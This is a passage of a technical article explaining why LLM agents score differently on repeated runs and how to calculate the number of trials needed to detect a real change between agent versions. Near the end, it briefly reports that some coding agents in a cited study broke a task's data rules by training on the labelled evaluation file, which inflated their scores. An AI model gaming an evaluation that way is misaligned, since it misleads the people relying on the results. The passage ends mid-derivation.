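# How many trials it takes to detect a change in a nondeterministic LLM agent

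## Why the same agent scores differently each time, and what a test has to decide

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, computing each fragment from all the text before it. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop with tools. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, gives it a task, and the model writes an action such as a search query or a shell command. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. According to Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A version of an agent is therefore one fixed combination of model, prompt, tools and harness, and changing any of them makes a new version.

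Developers compare versions of an agent on a test suite, a set of tasks that each have a check for success. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used suite, has 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and automated tests determine whether it has resolved the issue. An attempt is one execution of the agent on one task. A suite run is one attempt at every task in the suite, and its score is the share of tasks solved. Anthropic's guide calls a single attempt a "trial", but in a sample-size calculation a trial is whatever unit the experimenter repeats and counts. That can be an attempt or a suite run, so "nine trials" is ambiguous unless the unit is specified.

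Suppose an agent solves 170 tasks in a 500-task coding suite, or about 34%. If we run it again without changing anything, it might solve 166 tasks, and on a third run 178. Over many runs, its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. These figures closely match one of the twelve configurations in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, where Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two sampling settings, and ran each combination through the suite ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

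### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is sampling. A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, is a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and concentrates them on the top token when it is low. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent chooses among four actions with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, looking up the order has probability 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking a clarifying question 0.142 and denying the request 0.019. Software that samples from these probabilities will pick something other than the most likely action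 about 36 times in 100. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2.

The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so sampling alone would not make an agent unrepeatable. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model produce the same text token by token if they have the same weights, input, seed and arithmetic. Of these conditions, identical arithmetic is the hardest to meet.

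Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or alongside other requests. This variation matters most at that setting, which people choose when they want repeatable output. The software then always takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling, a procedure called greedy decoding. Regression suites and other everyday workflows rely on greedy decoding being reproducible, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

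The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, in floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. A language model performs enormous numbers of such sums. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, explains why the order varies. Servers group requests from many users into batches to save time, and the routines on the graphics processor choose how to split up a sum based on the batch size. The same request lands in a different batch each time, so its sums may be added in a different order. The raw token scores then differ in their last digits, which is enough to swap the top two tokens when they are nearly tied.

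Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) argues that output at temperature 0 varies mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size and with it the order in which numbers are summed. Many accounts instead blame the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish their work, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a graphics processor, gives exactly the same answer each time. He requested 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With routines rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 were identical. These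 routines are slower. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the better of two deterministic set-ups. Teams that host their own model can accept the slowdown, but commercial services usually don't offer that choice.

Few tokens are exposed to this effect. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 and recorded how far each token's probability moved. Tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, where several continuations compete, shifted more. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax curve is flat at its ends and steep in the middle, so the same variation changes mid-range probabilities more. The pattern held across four models and four types of processor, and larger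 batches made the shifts bigger. But an agent writes many tokens. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exposed, and each exposed token had a one-in-ten chance of flipping, a trajectory of 20,000 tokens would contain at least one flip in about 86% of attempts (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰).

The tools and the environment also add variation. An agent that reads a live web page or queries a database may take the same action twice and get different results, and fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page from changing. Time limits, retries and crashed containers also affect a run. When a second language model grades the work, as is common for tasks without unit tests, the grade can vary too.

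Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows how large such effects can be. Its engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model and harness under six different allowances of computing resources. Under the strictest allowance, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its allotted memory, and infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail. With no cap, these errors caused only 0.5% to fail, and the score was 6 percentage points higher. On SWE-bench, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 percentage points. The engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the model's responses, but they did not measure this.

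Test environments can also drift when outside software changes after a suite's release, as Buchanan, Linderman and Re describe in *Benchmarks as Software*. Their audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

These environmental effects can add either noise or bias. A brief memory spike that kills one attempt but not the next adds noise, which averages out over more repeats. If the memory allowance happens to increase when the new version is introduced, the change biases all of that version's attempts, and more repeats only make the wrong answer look more precise. Running both versions in the same period on matched machines protects against this bias.

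### How one token changes an outcome

A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but an agent acts on its text, and the result of each action enters the context for everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues traced this on a SWE-bench Verified task, which was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework, so that a program could loop over its pages directly. Two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B, both at temperature 0, began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

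The first tool calls then differed. One attempt searched a single file, whose path the model had assumed, and the other searched the whole directory. The assumed path was correct, but the first attempt later inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax, and failed. The wider search led to a closer look at the code and a working fix.

The difference at token 94 did not necessarily decide the outcome, because the two attempts could differ again at every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but their broader measurements also show that attempts diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler of the two scaffolds, the median first difference at the recommended temperature of 1.0 came at token 5, about 0.5% of the way through the attempt. At temperature 0, it came at token 56.

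That delay did not make the scores steadier, and the agent solved only 20.4% of the tasks at temperature 0, compared with 31.4% at temperature 1.0. A developer who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore be measuring a worse agent than the one users will get.

### Mean, variance, standard deviation and standard error

Four runs of one unchanged agent version on a 500-task suite solve 162, 166, 174 and 178 tasks, for scores of 32.4%, 33.2%, 34.8% and 35.6%. The mean score is 34.0%, and the four runs differ from it by −1.6, −0.8, +0.8 and +1.6 percentage points.

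The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances are 2.56, 0.64, 0.64 and 2.56, which add up to 6.40. Dividing by three, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 2.13 squared percentage points. We subtract one because the mean is calculated from the same four scores, so it is closer to them than the true long-run mean would be, which makes the squared distances slightly too small. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 1.46 points, and is in the same units as the score.

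With x̄ for the mean of n scores x₁ to xₙ, and s for the standard deviation:

s² = Σ (x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1)

standard error = s / √n

The standard error describes how far the mean would move if someone repeated the whole set of runs. For these four runs it is 1.46 / √4 = 0.73 points. With sixteen runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.37, but the standard deviation would stay at about 1.5 because the agent's scores would vary as much as before. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains that the standard deviation reflects the dispersion of the data and the standard error reflects the precision of the mean. The two are as easy to confuse in a "±" on a leaderboard as they are in medical reviews, where *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists mixing them up as one of the most common data-entry errors.

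The run-to-run variance, σ², is the variance over repeated trials of one unchanged version, and its square root, σ, is the standard deviation. Here σ² is the true value, and s², calculated from a handful of runs, is only an estimate of it. Some writers on agents say "variance" when they give a standard deviation, so readers should check the units before using a published figure in a formula.

### What the test has to decide

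A developer is comparing the current version of an agent with a candidate to replace it. Each version has a true score, which is its mean over infinitely many suite runs, but the developer sees only a few noisy scores from each. The null hypothesis is that the two true scores are equal. The developer uses a statistical test to calculate how large a difference noise alone would plausibly produce if they were equal, and reports a change only when the observed difference is larger.

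Suppose the developer runs the suite once on each version of the agent with σ = 1.5 points. The variances of two independent scores add, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.12 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the difference between two equal versions falls within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, or 4.2 points, in 95% of comparisons. A test that reports a change only when the difference exceeds 4.2 points in either direction therefore has a 5% probability of reporting a change when there is none. This probability is called the false-alarm rate and written α.

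The opposite error is missing a real change. Its probability is β, and the power of the test, 1 − β, is the probability of detecting a true change of a given size. If the candidate really is 2 points better, the observed differences scatter around 2 instead of 0, and only about 16% of them pass the 4.2-point threshold, so the developer would miss the improvement about five times out of six. Lowering the threshold would catch more real changes but also cause more false alarms. To reduce both errors at once, the developer has to reduce the noise, usually by running more trials.

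*How to calculate sample size in animal and human studies* lists 0.05 and 0.01 as common choices for α, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for β. Bjarnason and colleagues use an α of 0.05 and a power of 80% for their main recommendations. These values are conventions, and a team has good reason to use more power if missing a regression would have serious consequences.

When a test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, far more than 5% of the changes it reports can be false. Suppose a team tries 100 changes to its agent, of which 10 bring a true improvement and 90 do nothing. On average, a test with 80% power finds 8 of the 10 improvements and raises 4.5 false alarms among the 90, so roughly a third of its reports are wrong. With 16% power, it finds only 1.6 improvements and raises the same 4.5 false alarms, so about three quarters of its reports are wrong. Low power therefore makes a reported change less reliable,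 and it also makes a result of "no change detected" very weak evidence that nothing changed.

A test's power is defined only for a particular size of change. The difference to detect, written Δ, is the smallest true difference the test is designed to find, and the developer has to choose it before looking at the results. It should be the smallest difference that would affect the decision, such as the smallest gain that would justify a more expensive model or the smallest loss that would block a release. Δ can be large early in development. In its guide, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes tend to have large, visible effects, and notes that mature agents may need larger suites to detect smaller effects.

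The developer must also choose between a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, and a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement or only a decline. A two-sided test splits α between the two ends of the curve, which gives the factor 1.96. A one-sided test puts all of α at one end, which lowers the factor to 1.645. In the example, a one-sided test for improvement lowers the threshold from 4.2 points to 3.5 and raises the power to detect a 2-point improvement from 16% to 24%.

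There is a decent case for a one-sided test when the only question is whether to adopt the candidate. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* argues that in medicine, a new treatment that does harm and one that does nothing lead to the same decision, which is not to use it. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* is more cautious. It limits one-sided tests to cases where only one direction matters, adds that some investigators would never use them, and insists that the choice be made in advance. This last condition is the most important, because a developer who looks at the scores first and then tests in whichever direction they point doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%.

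Whether to use a one-sided or two-sided test for an agent depends on the test's purpose. A one-sided test is reasonable for a release gate that only checks for a drop in quality. A new model or a rewritten prompt may raise or lower the score, so a developer who wants to detect either change should use a two-sided test, which needs more trials.

Suppose an agent scores 33% on a single run of a suite, and its next version scores 35% on a single run. That gap is more than four times the standard deviation of the difference if σ is 0.3 points, but smaller than that standard deviation if σ is 1.5 points. We therefore can't tell whether the two scores reflect a real change until someone has measured the noise.

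## Run-to-run variance and how to measure it

The noise to measure is the run-to-run variance σ², which is the variance of the score for suite runs and of the pass/fail outcome for single attempts. Evaluations also report other kinds of spread, often under the same name, and three of them are easy to mistake for σ².

The spread between tasks can be mistaken for run-to-run variance. The 500 individual results of a run that scores 34% are ones and zeros with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. The score itself has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between suite runs, so confusing the two gives a variance about a thousand times too large.

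The spread between models is also separate from run-to-run variance. *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents compete in a simulated marketplace, ran each model ten times. The choice of model explained 64.8% of the variation in final net worth, and the other 35.2% was run-to-run variance, the differences between repeated runs of the same model. A standard deviation calculated across a whole leaderboard includes both.

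The standard error of a mean is also too small to use as an estimate of σ. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a suite of physics engineering tasks, ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times and reported a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the model's average score. According to the paper, this interval does not predict the result of a new run.

### The variance of a suite score

Suppose an attempt at task i succeeds with probability p_i. The outcome is 1 or 0, and its mean is p_i. A success misses the mean by 1 − p_i and a failure misses it by p_i, so the average squared miss is

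p_i(1 − p_i)² + (1 − p_i)p_i² = p_i(1 − p_i)

This variance is zero for a task the agent always solves or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Run-to-run noise therefore comes from tasks the agent solves only some of the time. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding benchmark, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 ran five times on 32 scenarios. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had results that varied between runs on the other 16.

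Averaging R attempts at a task divides the variance of its result by R. A suite score is the average over N tasks, and if the attempts are independent, its variance is the sum of the task variances divided by N². Writing σ_w² for the within-task variance, which is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the tasks, gives

variance of the score on these tasks = σ_w² / (NR)

This formula treats the tasks as given. If they are a random sample from a larger population, another sample would contain slightly easier or harder tasks. Let σ_b² be the between-task variance, meaning how much p differs from task to task. The average of N randomly chosen values of p has variance σ_b²/N, and this adds to the noise from the attempts:

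variance of the score over tasks and attempts = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R) / N

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to analyse 16 models on programming problems. Adding tasks reduces both parts, whereas adding attempts per task reduces only the within-task part.

### A fixed suite or a population of tasks

The right formula depends on the claim the developer wants to make. "The new prompt lowered our score on the regression suite" is a claim about only the tasks in that suite, so only σ_w²/(NR) matters. "The new prompt makes the agent worse at fixing Python bugs" also covers tasks outside the suite, so both variance terms matter.

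Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that people nearly always care about the wider claim. His exceptions are cases like a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to master a known list. He criticises Terminal-Bench for error bars that cover only the noise between runs. This criticism is fair for a public leaderboard, whose readers want to know which agent is better in general. It is less persuasive for a team checking a release against a suite built from its own customers' problems, because the team has promised to handle those specific tasks.

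The population formula also assumes that tasks are drawn at random, which is true of few suites. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public LeetCode problems, which they describe as a census of one time window, not a random draw. They report results for both targets. Most agent suites are hand-picked, so the between-task part gives only a rough idea of how far a score might move on similar tasks.

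All the suite runs behind the running example used the same 500 tasks, so its 1.5 points is a fixed-suite standard deviation.

### What 1.5 points implies

A common shortcut treats a suite run as 500 tosses of one biased coin. For a score of 34%, this binomial calculation gives

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 500) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

The observed figure was 1.5. The shortcut gives every task the same 34% chance, whereas a real agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, and those tasks contribute almost no noise. For pass/fail outcomes the two parts always add up to the binomial variance:

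σ_b² + σ_w² = p̄(1 − p̄)

Here p̄ is the average success chance, so the total variance is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.224. The observed standard deviation gives a within-task variance of 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125. The between-task variance is the remaining 0.112 or so, which means the total splits almost evenly between the two.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, expresses this split as one number:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

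The standard deviation on a fixed suite is the binomial figure multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example ρ is 0.50, which gives 2.12 × 0.71 = 1.5. The coin-toss calculation is exact when all tasks are equally hard (ρ = 0). At ρ = 1, every task has a fixed outcome, so repeated suite runs give identical scores.

The binomial figure of 2.1 points is the standard deviation of a single suite run when the tasks are a random sample, because it includes both the variance between tasks and the variance between repeated runs of the same task.

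With repeated attempts, the shortcut goes wrong for both targets. Suppose a developer runs the suite ten times and treats the 5,000 results as independent. The binomial standard error is then 0.67 points. For a wider population of tasks the correct figure is √((0.112 + 0.01125)/500), or 1.57 points, because ten attempts at one task say little about other tasks. The variance is too small by a factor called the design effect:

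design effect = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

With R = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5, and its square root, 2.35, is the ratio of 1.57 to 0.67. For the fixed suite, the correct standard error is 1.5/√10 = 0.47 points, so the pooled figure is instead about 40% too large. Zhou and colleagues found both errors in their data. With five runs per problem, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the problems they had.

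An even split may be fairly typical. Wang finds that the success chances of language models across the questions of a benchmark often follow a particular bell-less curve, the beta distribution with parameters p̄ and 1 − p̄, which piles up near 0 and 1. Its variance is exactly half of p̄(1 − p̄), so it implies ρ = 0.5. Someone with no repeated runs at all could use this for a first guess at the noise on a fixed suite:

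σ ≈ √(p̄(1 − p̄) / 2N)

For an agent that scores 34% on 500 tasks, the guess is 1.5 points. This is only a starting point, because the measured correlations below range from about 0.3 to above 0.9.

### Estimating the variance from task-level results

Separating the two parts of the variance takes at least two suite runs, because a single run gives only one outcome per task. A task with success chance p gives two different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks that change between runs estimates the within-task variance. In the running example, about 112 of the 500 tasks should change, but most of these changes cancel, so the number of tasks passed typically moves by only ten or so.

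With three attempts per task, the estimate is the share of tasks solved at least once, minus the share solved all three times, divided by three. This works because 1 − (1 − p)³ − p³ = 3p(1 − p). For any number of attempts, with p̂_i for the observed success rate on task i, Zhou and colleagues use

estimate of σ_w² = average over tasks of [R/(R − 1)] × p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

estimate of σ_b² = (variance of the p̂_i across tasks) − (estimate of σ_w²)/R

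The subtraction in the second formula is necessary because observed success rates differ partly by luck. Two tasks that both have a true success rate of 50% can show rates of 0% and 100% after two attempts each.

Dividing the within-task estimate by N gives σ² for a suite run. A developer could also take the variance of the suite scores, but this wastes information. Wang compares the two methods in a simulation with 100 questions, five attempts at each and a success chance of one half. Estimates from the five suite scores had about 500 times the variance of those from the question-level results. A success chance of one half is unusually favourable to the question-level method. At 10%, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 33, which is still a large gain for the effort of keeping the task results.

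The task-level method assumes that chance affects each task separately, but an overloaded server or a shortage of memory can lower many results in the same suite run. The variance of the suite scores includes these shared effects, while the task-level estimate largely misses them, so it is worth calculating both. If the standard deviation of the suite scores is much larger than √(σ_w²/N), and there are enough runs to rule out chance, something is probably shifting the results of whole runs.

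### Ten runs each of twelve coding agents

The most direct measurements on a large suite come from Bjarnason and colleagues, whose 60,000 attempts supplied the running example. They ran Qwen3-32B and its coding-tuned descendant DeepSWE-preview on their own processors, and used the larger Devstral-2 through its maker's commercial service. They tested two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features and was the training environment for DeepSWE-preview. The last two columns below are calculated from their means and standard deviations.

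| Model | Scaffold | Temperature | Mean score (%) | SD between suite runs (points) | Binomial SD (points) | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.77 |
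| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.45 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.37 |

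The standard deviations run from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and all twelve are below the binomial figure. The median implied correlation is 0.49. The individual values of ρ are much less certain than two decimals suggest, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation and the formula squares it. The 0.07 for Qwen3-32B is probably due to chance.

You can also estimate ρ from how consistently the agent solves the same tasks. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. Fitting a beta distribution to these shares gives a ρ between 0.56 and 0.62, a little above the 0.50 from the suite scores. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the same method gives 0.71 to 0.73, against 0.74 in the table.

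Bjarnason and colleagues also report the gap between the best and worst of each set of ten runs, which ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. These gaps are about as large as expected from the standard deviations, since ten draws from a normal distribution span 3.1 standard deviations on average. The gap illustrates the noise vividly but is a poor input for calculations, because it tends to grow with the number of runs.

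Temperature 0 did not reduce the noise. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs and the same in the other two. Pooled over the pairs, the variance was 46% higher, but a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. The data therefore don't establish that temperature 0 increases the noise.

The scaffold seems to matter more. R2E-Gym had a higher standard deviation than nano-agent in all six comparisons, and its pooled variance was 1.9 times as large. A ratio this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, although the comparison was not planned in advance. A team that changes its scaffold should therefore measure the variance again.

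### Intraclass correlations in other evaluations

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, made far more attempts at far fewer tasks. They used GAIA, 165 questions at three difficulty levels that require reasoning and tools, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents. Most models attempted each question 64 times. A language model graded the answers, and queries that took longer than 120 seconds counted as failures, so the within-task variance includes some noise from grading and slow responses.

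On GAIA, GPT-4o with web search had correlations of 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30 at the three levels, and GPT-5 with web search had 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63. On FRAMES, the correlations for eight model set-ups ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

The paper's GAIA results show how much the design effect can matter. GPT-4o averaged 22.7% accuracy on the 53 easiest questions. The standard-error formula printed there treats all 3,392 attempts as independent, which would give a 95% interval of ±1.4 points, but the reported interval is ±8.7 points. The design effect accounts for the difference. It is 1 + 63 × 0.561, or about 36, and the interval widens by the square root of that, about six times.

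Mustahsan and colleagues also report that the correlation falls with more attempts per question. For GPT-4o on the middle level, it was 0.706 with two attempts and 0.662 with 64. They attribute this to regression to the mean, but a simpler explanation is that their estimator does not subtract σ_w²/R, so luck inflates the between-task variance when attempts are few. Starting from their 64-attempt figures and leaving out the subtraction gives 0.71 at two attempts, almost exactly what they found. The omission barely affects their estimates at 64 attempts.

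The paper's main advice is to trust an accuracy improvement only if the intraclass correlation (ρ) improves too. This is a poor rule for comparing versions, because ρ is a ratio and a test depends on the absolute noise. At GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o had the lowest correlation in the study, 0.30, but it answered only 6.6% of questions correctly, so its results had little room to vary. Its within-task variance was about 0.04, while GPT-5 had double the correlation and a within-task variance of about 0.09. On those 26 questions, GPT-4o's score would be steadier despite its lower correlation, with a standard deviation between runs of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 6 for GPT-5.

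The correlation also depends heavily on the kind of work. Zhou and colleagues graded 15,840 programs from 16 models, with 99 problems, two prompts and five runs each, and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems. The models wrote each program in a single response, without tools and at a low temperature of 0.3, so two runs had fewer opportunities to diverge. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.31 for task completion. On all nine of its metrics, results varied more between repeated trials of the same scenario than between scenarios. On a fixed suite, a correlation of 0.74 reduces the standard deviation to about half the binomial figure, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it only to 84%.

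Anyone using a published intraclass correlation should check what the groups were. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates one between different configurations attempting the same task. A high value means that the configurations differ. It doesn't measure how task difficulty varies, so putting it into the formulas above would give a meaningless answer.

### One task, repeated 52 times

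When a team cares about only one task, such as improving one forecasting model, there is no between-task variance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied this case with 584 runs of coding agents on open-weight models. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and edited the code to improve the predictions. The score was the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw.

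In the main experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three agents with each of two models, 52 times per pairing. The median standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When they compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

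Almost all of this spread came from differences in the quality of the programs the agents delivered, not from the scoring. With a million test flights, the standard error of one AUC was about 0.0005, and retraining a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002.

The study also found that a larger model from the same family improved the AUC by 0.0091, with a 95% interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115. With about 150 runs of each model, the gain is almost certainly real. But a developer who ran each model once would have seen the smaller one score higher 28% of the time.

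The variance depended on which runs were included and which data they were scored on. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Keeping them raised the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, which is 54% more variance. Scoring the delivered programs on flights from a later year halved the spread between runs. A team therefore needs to choose its exclusion rules and scoring data before it measures σ, and use the same ones in the test.

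The 0.0107 figure comes from one task with a continuous score, so it does not transfer to other work. But the design is easy to copy, and it is more informative than a suite average for a team with one important task.

### Newer agents and longer tasks

The agents in these three studies are no longer the strongest available. Bjarnason and colleagues tested open-weight models well below the current frontier, and Mustahsan and colleagues ran their evaluations in October 2025. Bjarnason and colleagues also used scaffolds that keep the whole conversation, whereas many production agents summarise earlier steps to save space. They expected longer tasks to increase variance, because early differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this.

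More recent data show that frontier agents are still far from repeatable. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The models ran with five harnesses and three effort settings, and made three attempts at each task in each set-up. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 62.5% of attempts. It solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times, which gives a within-task variance of (0.751 − 0.488)/3 = 0.088. Across all 94 combinations of model and harness, the within-task variance was 0.111, close to the 0.1125 in the running example. On a 500-task suite, these variances would produce run-to-run standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.5 points. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, so part of this variance may come from the grader.

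The ShellBench results also provide a check on the formula. For GPT-6 Astra, each of the three repeated scores in a harness covers 300 attempts, so the standard deviation of those scores should be √(0.088/300), or 1.7 points. The reported values in the five harnesses were 0.3, 0.6, 1.1, 2.5 and 2.5. Their root mean square is 1.7, which matches the prediction, although the individual values vary widely. Most of that variation may come from estimating each standard deviation from only three scores.

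The same caution applies to *EvoWeb* (2026), a web-development benchmark with 32 applications. Over three runs on a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had about 0.025. With three runs each, two equally noisy models would show at least a sixfold ratio in about one comparison in twenty, and comparing several models makes such a ratio more likely to appear by chance. *EvoWeb* also divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two, which makes each standard deviation about 18% too small.

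*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models differ in consistency. It tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts but solved only 10.9% of tasks every time. Fitting a beta distribution to these figures gives correlations between attempts at the same task of about 0.76 for Opus and 0.45 for Qwen. The corresponding run-to-run standard deviations in the score for the full suite are roughly 1.0 and 1.6 points.

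Consistency also varies on Terminal-Bench. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran recent frontier models five times on 66 of its tasks, and 27% to 42% of tasks changed outcome bands, depending on the model. An agent's variance has to fall as its score approaches 100%. If ρ were still 0.5, an agent that solves 95% of a 500-task suite would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

The best evidence for long tasks comes from *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents up to eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs and scored them on the average share of running time saved. Over three runs, the standard deviation of this score was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview, a model from Tencent. Both exceed the 1.5 points in the running example, but the suite is also much smaller. Multiplying by √32 gives about 14 and 25 points per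 task, compared with about 34 for the pass/fail tasks in the running example. Scores with partial credit usually vary less than pass/fail results, so we can't tell from this comparison whether longer tasks are noisier.

Liu and colleagues also separated the agent's variation from scoring noise by freezing the submitted programs and scoring them again without rerunning the agents. The scores still varied, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, partly because timings fluctuated and partly because some programs passed the correctness checks one time and failed them another. For GPT-6 Astra, scoring accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, though that share is very uncertain because there were only three runs. A team can score a frozen submission several times without any model calls to find out whether a more stable grader would reduce σ² before paying for more attempts.

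## From variance to the number of trials

A team can calculate how many trials its test needs from σ, the difference Δ it wants to detect, the false-alarm rate α and the power 1 − β. In the derivation below, a trial is one run of the suite, and each version gets n trials.

### Deriving the formula

The mean of n independent suite scores has variance σ²/n. Variances add, so the difference between the two versions' means has variance 2σ²/n. Its standard error is the square root of that:

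standard error of the difference = σ√(2/n)

With σ = 1.5 points and nine runs per version, this is 0.71 points.

The false-alarm rate sets the threshold for reporting a change. Let z_q be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. If the versions are equally good, the observed difference lands more than z₁₋α/₂ standard errors from zero with probability α, so

threshold = z₁₋α/₂ × σ√(2/n)

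For α = 0.05, z is 1.96 and the threshold is 1.39 points.

Now suppose the candidate really is better by Δ. The observed differences scatter around Δ with the same standard error, and the developer detects the change whenever one exceeds the threshold. For this to happen with probability 1 − β, the threshold must lie z₁₋β standard errors below Δ:

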